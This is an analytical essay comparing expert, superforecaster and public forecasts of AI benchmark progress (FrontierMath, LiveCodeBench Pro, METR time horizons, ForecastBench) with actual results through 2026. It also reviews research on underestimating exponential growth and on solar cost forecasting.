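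Respondents' forecasts of public concern were too high rather than too low. In Gallup's polls, about 0.4% of Americans were naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. Some forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number.

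Respondents gave chances of 60% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy from low to medium, and it raised both. They gave only a 30% chance that its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reach high. The organizers counted that as having happened, though in May they had expected to void the question because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

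### How much one year can show

These forecasts covered only a year, while those in the 2022 tournament covered more than two. The organizers also told respondents the current scores, whereas many of the tournament's first-stage superforecasters apparently started from an old MATH record. Being given the scores may explain some of the better performance, even though two of them were out of date.

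Like the tournament's four AI outcomes, the five benchmark results are not independent. Epoch AI found that the scores were strongly correlated and suggested that they may reflect a single underlying ability that some models have more of than others.

The survey had no superforecaster group to compare with its respondents. Metaculus listed the same questions, but in early 2025 the benchmark questions with a displayed forecaster count had only three or four forecasters each.

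Cotra, one of the survey's best forecasters, did less well the next year. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by December AI systems would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks, the research organization METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do so on tasks of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous record holder. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she also pointed to several very large programming projects that AI systems had completed.

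In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by August systems were reaching her other milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI.

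## Expert and superforecaster panels in 2025 and 2026

Experts and superforecasters kept making forecasts about AI after the 2022 tournament, and in one case the event had probably happened before their forecasts were published. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published on 1 July 2025, both groups estimated when an AI system would match a team of expert virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test paper had reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while individual virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties. A team should do better than its average member, so these two scores don't prove that the model had met the standard, but the institute thought it probably had, which would make most of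 the forecasts at least five years too late.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now gathers such forecasts from a standing panel, LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel started in June 2025 and answers five or six questions roughly once a month. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

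Anyone could enter the Hypermind contest or the AI Digest survey, but LEAP's experts came by invitation or referral. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited researchers, contributors to the largest AI models and staff of well-known think tanks. Among those who accepted, about 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with the dangers of AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changes the results.

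Experts earn $2,000 for a year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about 8 minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, or about 16 per question, including the written explanation. The survey software stops its clock when a panelist leaves the page, so the true times are probably longer. Even so, participants in the 2022 tournament typically put in much more effort.

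The panel scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. For a quantity such as a test score, each panelist gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and receives a penalty for each. If the forecast for percentile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) is q and the result is x, the penalty is τ(x − q) when the result is above the forecast and (1 − τ)(q − x) when it is below. At the 75th percentile, the penalty for being a point too low is three times the penalty for being a point too high, so the best answer is the value that the panelist believes the result has a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

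For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the median expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. The result was 40.7%, so the penalties were 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15, for a total of 9.35. The public's forecasts of 20%, 27% and 35% had a total penalty of 16.3. This scoring rule gives panelists a reason to report their real uncertainty, but it covers only the middle half of each distribution. On MATH, the result lay above the 95th percentile of the Hypermind crowd's forecast. Nobody can check LEAP's forecasts for the same error because its panelists never state a 95th percentile.

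### Forecasts and results on three measures

LEAP has asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that was also in the AI Digest survey, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. It has also asked about METR's time horizons. The 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

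| Measure and target date | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Public's median | What AI systems reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
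| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | at least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The 23% limit comes from Benjamin Todd, a panelist who reports that his own forecast of 23% was well above the average in all three groups.

### FrontierMath

Panelists made their FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025. The institute told them that the best score was 19%, from April. A model from June 2024 had scored about 1%. A straight line through those two points reaches 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The experts' median forecasts were 31% and 55%, so the typical expert expected slower progress than the linear trend. In August 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 raised the record to 29%, two points below the median expert's forecast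 for the end of the year.

The miss for 2025 was ordinary, since the result fell just inside the median expert's middle range. The later forecasts did much worse. For the end of 2030, the median expert's 75th percentile was 93%, so the typical expert saw at most a one-in-four chance of a higher score. AI systems passed that score more than four years early. Still, 23% of experts had forecast at least 90% by 2030.

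The explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote show how these groups' reasoning differed. One panelist with a high forecast started from other benchmarks, recalling that the best MATH score rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and by analogy thought 70% to 80% or more plausible for FrontierMath by 2028. Another pointed out that GPQA, a difficult set of science questions from late 2023, was saturated in under two years. Owain Evans had recommended this kind of base rate after the Hypermind contest.

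Panelists with low forecasts relied more on the particulars of the case. They doubted that there was enough good mathematical training data, that language models could be creative enough for advanced mathematics, or that AI companies cared about the test. They often argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat end of an S-shaped curve. This was a strange argument when the best score was 19%, because a symmetrical S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so the steepest part could be over only if the ceiling were below 38%. Murphy and colleagues selected these quotations from many, so the quotations don't show how common each kind of reasoning was. But the low forecasts quoted seem to come from an inside view of what language models can't do, and some of the high ones come from base rates.

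AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 result more accurately than LEAP's panelists, at least five months earlier. But many of AI Digest's respondents had just seen OpenAI report a higher score for o3 than the 19% that LEAP's panelists started from.

In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The 94% score that Todd reports is almost certainly from the corrected version, while the 40.7% is from the old one, so part of the rise may come from corrections to the problems and answers. Under LEAP's rules, if anyone changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original April 2025 set, where a model could lose the point for solving a flawed problem correctly.

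Flawed problems can lower the score only so far, though. If every flawed problem in the original set is impossible to get right, and 42% of the problems LEAP asked about are flawed, a system that solves 94% of the sound problems would score 0.94 × 58%, or about 55%. That equals the experts' median forecast for the end of 2027, fifteen months before that date. Many of the errors were probably less serious, which would make the score higher. The 2027 forecast was therefore too low, or at best about right, under any reading of the rules. The 2030 forecast could still look reasonable on the original set, but only because of the flawed problems.

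### LiveCodeBench Pro

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Panelists made these forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

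Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard subset had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%), and three more would have made 53%. Todd's number probably comes from another model or another quarter's problems. The 33% is the safer figure because the institute has said that the question will resolve at no less than that. Both scores are far above the experts' median.

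The test has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven points and luck can affect the score. The experts' forecast of 14% is about two problems. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one of several such systems would do so is higher. The same commenter noted that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total, so the commenter thought the improvement was smaller than the scores suggest. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the jump, but the panelists were forecasting the score itself, and the median expert had expected that score to take five years.

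### METR's time horizon

The panel's METR forecasts come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd dates the same milestone to April, perhaps because he uses the model's date rather than the date of METR's measurement.

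These forecasts also implied a slowdown. An increase from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December is growth of about 3.2 times a year. In LEAP's first survey, one panelist had read METR's data as showing growth of 4 to 10 times a year, and Murphy and colleagues commented that the actual rate was likely in that range. At those rates, 1.5 hours would grow to between about 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of 2026, and all three medians are below that range.

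Panelists also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take at least three years to grow by another factor of 2.4. The medians of two separate questions need not be consistent, since a few pessimists can push a date far into the future. Still, the typical expert seems to have expected growth to fall below the trend soon after 2026.

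Superforecasters expected the fastest progress of the three groups here, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had usually expected less than the AI experts. The same reversal appears in the panel's dates for artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defines as a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at reasonable cost. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had put a somewhat similar milestone at 2060 and experts had put it at 2046. The definition and the experts are different from those in 2022, but superforecasters as a group have clearly moved to earlier dates.

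The institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Forecasters who had already accounted for everything foreseeable would be as likely to lower their estimates as to raise them, so the rise suggests that the earlier estimates were too low. This is weak evidence, because one run of surprising news can move everyone's estimates at once. The changes also went in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their estimates by more than a full level and 11% lowering them by more than a full level.

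The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. On average, superforecasters predicted 14% for rapid progress, experts 23% and the public 26%. Murphy and colleagues first presented the experts' figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

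### Benjamin Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October 2026, compares forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who assumed the company heads' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

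The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the 2022 tournament, but LEAP's medians support it less well. The two groups' medians were similar on FrontierMath, and superforecasters' median was slightly higher on METR's time horizon. Todd also cites a revenue forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

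He also scored five of his own LEAP forecasts, which he describes as formal but rushed.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Latest result he reports | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | much too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | much too slow |
| METR 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 | 3 hours in April 2026 | on track |
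| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | could be on track |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026, for two companies | perhaps too high, but within his range |

The 2026 date in the first row may be a mistake, because LEAP's first survey covered FrontierMath at the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd calls himself more bullish than most, but 32% for the end of 2026 would be below the path of the experts' median forecasts, which rise from 31% for 2025 to 55% for 2027. For the end of 2025, 32% would be just above their median. The forecast was too low for either date.

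One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older one. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A forecaster who assumed a rate halfway between the two, or 1.45 times the old one, would expect about three-quarters of the progress that the faster trend would bring. Forecasting a rate between the two is reasonable when it is unclear which trend will last. The resulting error is moderate, and would have been in the other direction if progress had slowed.

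His other reason is that he treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. On a log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to a rise from 10% to 20% than to one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who overlooks this will underestimate further gains on a test whose scores have just begun to rise, as FrontierMath's had in early 2025.

There is little evidence for Todd's belief that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. LEAP collected its LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts in late November and December 2025, and his was far too low. His 2026 METR forecast was on track but had not resolved when he wrote.

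Any review done before the deadlines will find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters are unbiased, because a forecast of a record score is proved too low as soon as a system beats it but can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's two failed forecasts were both too low, and his other three were still open. Early review can't explain the results on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores beat the forecasts by wide margins well ahead of time, but it makes "almost everyone underestimated it" harder to establish from a list of unfinished questions. Todd also chose the questions and judged his own answers, including the informal predictions in his 2025 article, about half of which he considers too slow. He thinks he and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

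Todd's example of AI at work has another explanation. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives a figure of 5.7% for that date. Panelists had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study by economists, so they were forecasting a doubling. The later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 4.1% is the right starting point and measures the same thing as Todd's figure, usage grew only about 1.4-fold. In that case, panelists would have started from too low a value and overestimated growth.

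Ajeya Cotra had also graded her own forecasts for 2026 and found errors in the same direction. These two reviews help show how the errors came about, but people who publish their mistakes are a poor sample for measuring how common such errors are.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to Todd, the project estimates that progress has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario takes about 13 to 17 months. Many readers considered the scenario extreme, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

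The overall figure combines errors in both directions. The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario also described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median expectation. They should therefore have expected reality to be slower than the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not by itself show that they were too optimistic. As with Todd and Cotra, the forecasters made the estimate themselves.

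### Researchers' forecasts about unsolved mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians have solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated it, which Todd expects could take several years. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on other mathematics problems. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the rest could contain errors. If the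 Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Until it is validated, the evidence that they were badly wrong comes from less famous problems, and how much those count depends on how similar a problem must be to a Millennium Prize Problem to fit the survey's description.

LEAP's forecasters expected this kind of event sooner, but their question was easier because AI needed only to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public mostly agreed. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. A single such event is weak evidence against a 10% forecast, but stronger evidence against the forecast in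 which half of all researchers placed it after 2054.

Experts who gave a high probability for 2030 often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Some others dismissed company claims, and one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Forecasters had no past AI successes from which to calculate a base rate, so their estimates depended heavily on whose claims they believed.

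Sarma and colleagues note that researchers' median date for human-level AI had already moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. They leave open whether this came from real learning or from an old habit of placing such systems 15 to 25 years in the future. That habit would push the dates later over time, but the median moved 14 years earlier, which is hard to explain unless researchers were responding at least partly to events.

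### When AI would match superforecasters

In its fifth survey, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test that compares AI forecasts with those a group of superforecasters made in 2024. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute published the results in February 2026 and called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to that description because many who gave early dates had also written that the test's design made an AI win easier. The human forecasts are not updated and concern different questions from the ones AI systems now answer, many questions are about weather, sports or prices, and so many systems enter that one may win by luck. The full report mentions such doubts, but the short summary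 omits some of them.

The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in how people compare it with AI. It concerns what beating the test would mean, so the forecast dates can still prove right or wrong, and they already look late. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in 15 months. The institute projected equality for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the test, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company.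 Extrapolating published scores in a straight line was therefore more accurate than the median forecast of any of the three groups, though LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, which is a slightly higher bar than matching them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had grown from 8.9 points at the end of 2024 to 17.7 and then to 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so a forecaster who extended that trend would not have predicted its later fall.

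These comparisons mostly involve questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that those lean toward the shortest time spans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates AI as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions, but the specialists consulted for it thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

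## Growth curves outside AI: laboratory experiments and solar power costs

When LEAP's panelists forecast FrontierMath scores and METR's time horizon, the typical answer implied that progress would soon fall below its recent trend. Since the 1970s, psychologists have seen people do much the same with ordinary number series. Similarly, the cost of solar power has repeatedly fallen faster than influential models projected. Neither case involves AI, so they help show whether people underpredict fast change in general, and whether forecasts based on historical rates would have done better.

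### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the early years of an index that grew about 2.7-fold a year from 1970 and asked them to estimate its value in 1979, the tenth year. At that rate, the index would reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave an estimate less than half that.

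*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that a simple model fits these answers well. People continue the series with a constant growth factor, but the factor is too small. If the true factor is eᵇ per step, people apply αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For the index above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would expect the index to grow 22% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 over five years, while the true growth multiplies it by 148. Showing people more data points did not make their answers more accurate.

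Wagenaar and Sagaria treated the continued exponential as the right answer, which is open to question. Few real quantities grow 148-fold in five years, so a participant who doubted that this one would was arguably sensible. Experiments that state the growth rate avoid this problem because the answer can be calculated from the question. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports one such experiment about an epidemic, in which the correct answers match 974 cases growing for 30 days.

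| Growth as the question described it | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The two slow descriptions are nearly equivalent, and so are the two fast ones, yet people did much better with doubling times. Errors were also larger for faster epidemics. But these were intuitive answers, and a skilled forecaster who has a growth rate can use a calculator, though they must still judge whether the growth will continue.

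### Trend damping as a mistake or a habit

People also underestimate change in series that are not exponential. Their forecasts tend to be too low when a series is rising and too high when it is falling, according to Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues' *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (2017). One explanation is that people start from the average of recent values and adjust too little. If the last three values are 10, 20 and 30, their average is 20 and the trend leads to 40, so someone who adjusts only three-quarters of the way from 20 to 40 forecasts 35. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists the latest observation, the mean of the whole series and the forecaster's own first guess as other possible starting points.

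People do not always damp trends, however. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants' extensions of straight lines were precise and largely unbiased.

Another explanation is that people have learned from experience that growth usually levels off. Harvey and Reimers tested the two explanations against each other in 2013. If people only adjusted too little, they would damp every trend, but participants forecast more change than the trend implied when a series was already slowing or had a shallow slope. Their forecasts for a given series also depended on which other series they had seen in the session, although damping persisted among people who forecast only one series. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people are adapted to the rates of growth and decay typical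 of their surroundings.

On this account, damping is a kind of base rate that forecasters apply without stating it. It should work well for typical series and badly for exceptional ones, but forecasters can't tell from the experiments whether a new series is typical or exceptional.

### Whether displays and instruction help

Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale can remove much of the bias toward underestimating it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each extrapolated 20 epidemic graphs. They underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and when the epidemic was more advanced, while their predictions on logarithmic scales were close to the target. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, however, participants underestimated growth on the ordinary scale and overestimated it on the logarithmic one, where they also misread the small tick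 marks. The ordinary scale was much easier to read, with about 90% correct answers on the first three questions, but about 40% of the people using it made mistakes when they had to compare two curves and predict their growth.

Other changes to the presentation also help. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) found in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* that showing raw case numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that the bias was considerably smaller for falling series, but even then only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers matched the statistical norm.

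Short instruction also works, at least when it includes the growth rate. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. This changed their perception of the virus's growth compared with a control group (p = 0.003). The researchers gave participants the growth rate, which someone forecasting a new technology has to estimate.

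These experiments mostly involved members of the public. The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, provides a closer test of experienced forecasters. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 Metaculus users on six questions. Most individuals underestimated the outbreak, and the value each thought most likely tended to follow the latest reported count.

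Even so, an equal-weight combination of their forecasts for two to eight weeks ahead beat three simple rules: a no-change forecast, a linear trend and a doubling-time model that continued exponential growth. At one week ahead, the no-change forecast was the most accurate. So although the users damped the trend, replacing their judgment with a plain exponential would have made the forecasts worse.

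The software may explain part of the crowd's success. Some questions used a logarithmic scale, which gave people's distributions long upper tails, perhaps unintentionally, and those tails often included the outcome. The distributions also extended too low. A week before the deadline, the crowd's 10th percentile for total cases in Canada was 38, which was impossible because Canada had already reported 260.

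### Solar costs and the models that missed them

Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year on average, and a price that falls by the same percentage every year declines exponentially.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) compares the record with 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installed solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and climate together and inform much climate policy. The table converts the yearly rates into the cost remaining after ten years.

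| Solar costs, 2010 to 2020 | Yearly decline | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the model projections | 2.6% | 77% |
| Fastest model projections | under 6% | more than 54% |
| Continuing the long-run 10% decline | 10% | 35% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

The 10% row is only a rough comparison, because that rate describes modules rather than whole systems and includes data up to 2013. Still, the historical rate would have come much closer than any of the projections. It would have put costs about 1.8 times too high, while the average projection put them almost four times too high.

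Way and colleagues blame limits that modelers had built in. Many models capped how fast solar power could spread or set a floor below which its costs could never fall. The modelers were assuming that the trend would slow. Way and colleagues knew of no good evidence for the floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

Outdated starting values also mattered. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compared about 570 scenarios from 13 such models with its own forecasts for 2040. About 85% of the scenarios had solar investment costs above the paper's median forecast. Many had overstated what solar power cost at the time, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected those starting values, their median agreed with most of the scenarios. When a cost falls by 12% a year, a forecast that starts from a three-year-old figure is 47% too high in every later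 year, even if its rate of decline is right.

Experts may also hesitate to publish forecasts of steep change. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast. Nobody measured how often experts hold back for this reason, but it would lead them to underestimate progress, as the forecasts did.

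### Simple rules against expert judgment

Farmer and Lafond's rule forecasts a technology's cost using only its past costs. It calculates the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the past m years and continues that trend from the latest value. If p is today's cost and μ is the average change, the forecast for τ years ahead is p × e^(μτ).

The rule also says how wide the forecast should be. Suppose the yearly changes in the logarithm vary around their average with standard deviation K, independently from year to year. The variance of the forecast error is then

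K²(τ + τ²/m).

The K²τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the K²τ²/m term comes from estimating the average rate on limited data. If a cost has fallen 10% a year for 20 years and K is 0.1, the median forecast ten years ahead is 35% of today's cost, and the 90% interval runs from about 18% to 66%. Solar's cost in 2020 was 20% of its 2010 cost, which would fall just inside that interval.

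Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on 53 technologies by making forecasts from earlier data and checking them against later data. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. Wright's law, a popular alternative, ties cost to production instead of time, so that each doubling of the total ever produced lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the two perform similarly for many products because production tends to grow exponentially, which makes their forecasts close.

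*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison with experts. The researchers studied six energy technologies with both observed costs and expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of probable costs. They also forecast costs with four versions of the simple rules, some based on time and some on production, using only data from before various past dates. They compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

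The simple rules gave median forecasts closer to the actual cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies, and the rules' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Both approaches still gave medians above the actual cost for five of the six. The paper suggests that widespread policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, a change that a rule fitted to earlier data would miss.

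Meng and her co-authors warn against concluding that simple rules beat experts in general, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of their study by the climate research centre CMCC. The study covers only six technologies, and their costs are correlated, so a single boom in clean energy could explain most of the result.

Forecasts based on historical trends can also underestimate change, as onshore wind costs show. In a 2015 survey, experts gave a low-cost estimate that they thought had a 10% chance of proving right, but costs had fallen below it by 2019–2020, according to a Berkeley Lab technical brief. Over the preceding five years, costs had fallen by 35% to 46% with each doubling of installed wind power. That was two to four times the long-term rate, so a forecast that extended the long-term rate would also have missed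 much of the decline.

For nuclear power, by contrast, experts expected too much progress, as the 2022 tournament's participants did for hydrogen and carbon capture. The cost of nuclear power in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three over the decades Farmer and Lafond examined, while official and expert forecasts were consistently too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolating the actual trend would not have predicted falling costs.

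### Which rate, and of what

Solar costs had historically fallen so fast that a forecaster could start from the base rate, make no adjustment, and expect them to fall by about two-thirds in a decade. This depends on treating the rate as a percentage decline. If a cost that fell from $100 to $90 last year kept falling by $10 a year, it would reach zero in nine more years, which is absurd.

It also depends on choosing solar power's own record as the reference class. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant, so a forecaster who used all technologies as the reference class would have predicted little change in solar costs. The same forecast would have been right for most other technologies. People also tend to pick solar power as an example because its costs fell so far.

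Even with the right record, a forecaster has to decide what to extrapolate. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine, which gets about 4% cheaper each year, and the other costs of building a wind farm, which have not fallen. Extrapolating each part separately gives a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas a single curve for the total has no floor. For solar, both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12% a year, so the choice hardly matters. Similarly, *The structure of technological learning* finds that for machines that split water into hydrogen, different reasonable ways of grouping the costs lead to materially different forecasts, even with the same assumed learning rate.

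Test scores are harder to forecast from past trends than solar costs. Solar forecasters had decades of yearly prices, which fell at a fairly steady proportional rate. Many benchmarks have only a year or two of scores, sometimes with one large jump, and companies often stop reporting a test soon after models master it. Scores also can't grow at a constant proportional rate for long because they are capped at 100%.

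## What the misses have in common: starting point, speed and spread

A forecast of a test score combines a current score, an expected rate of gain and a range around the result. Forecasters made errors in each of these parts, sometimes in more than one at once.

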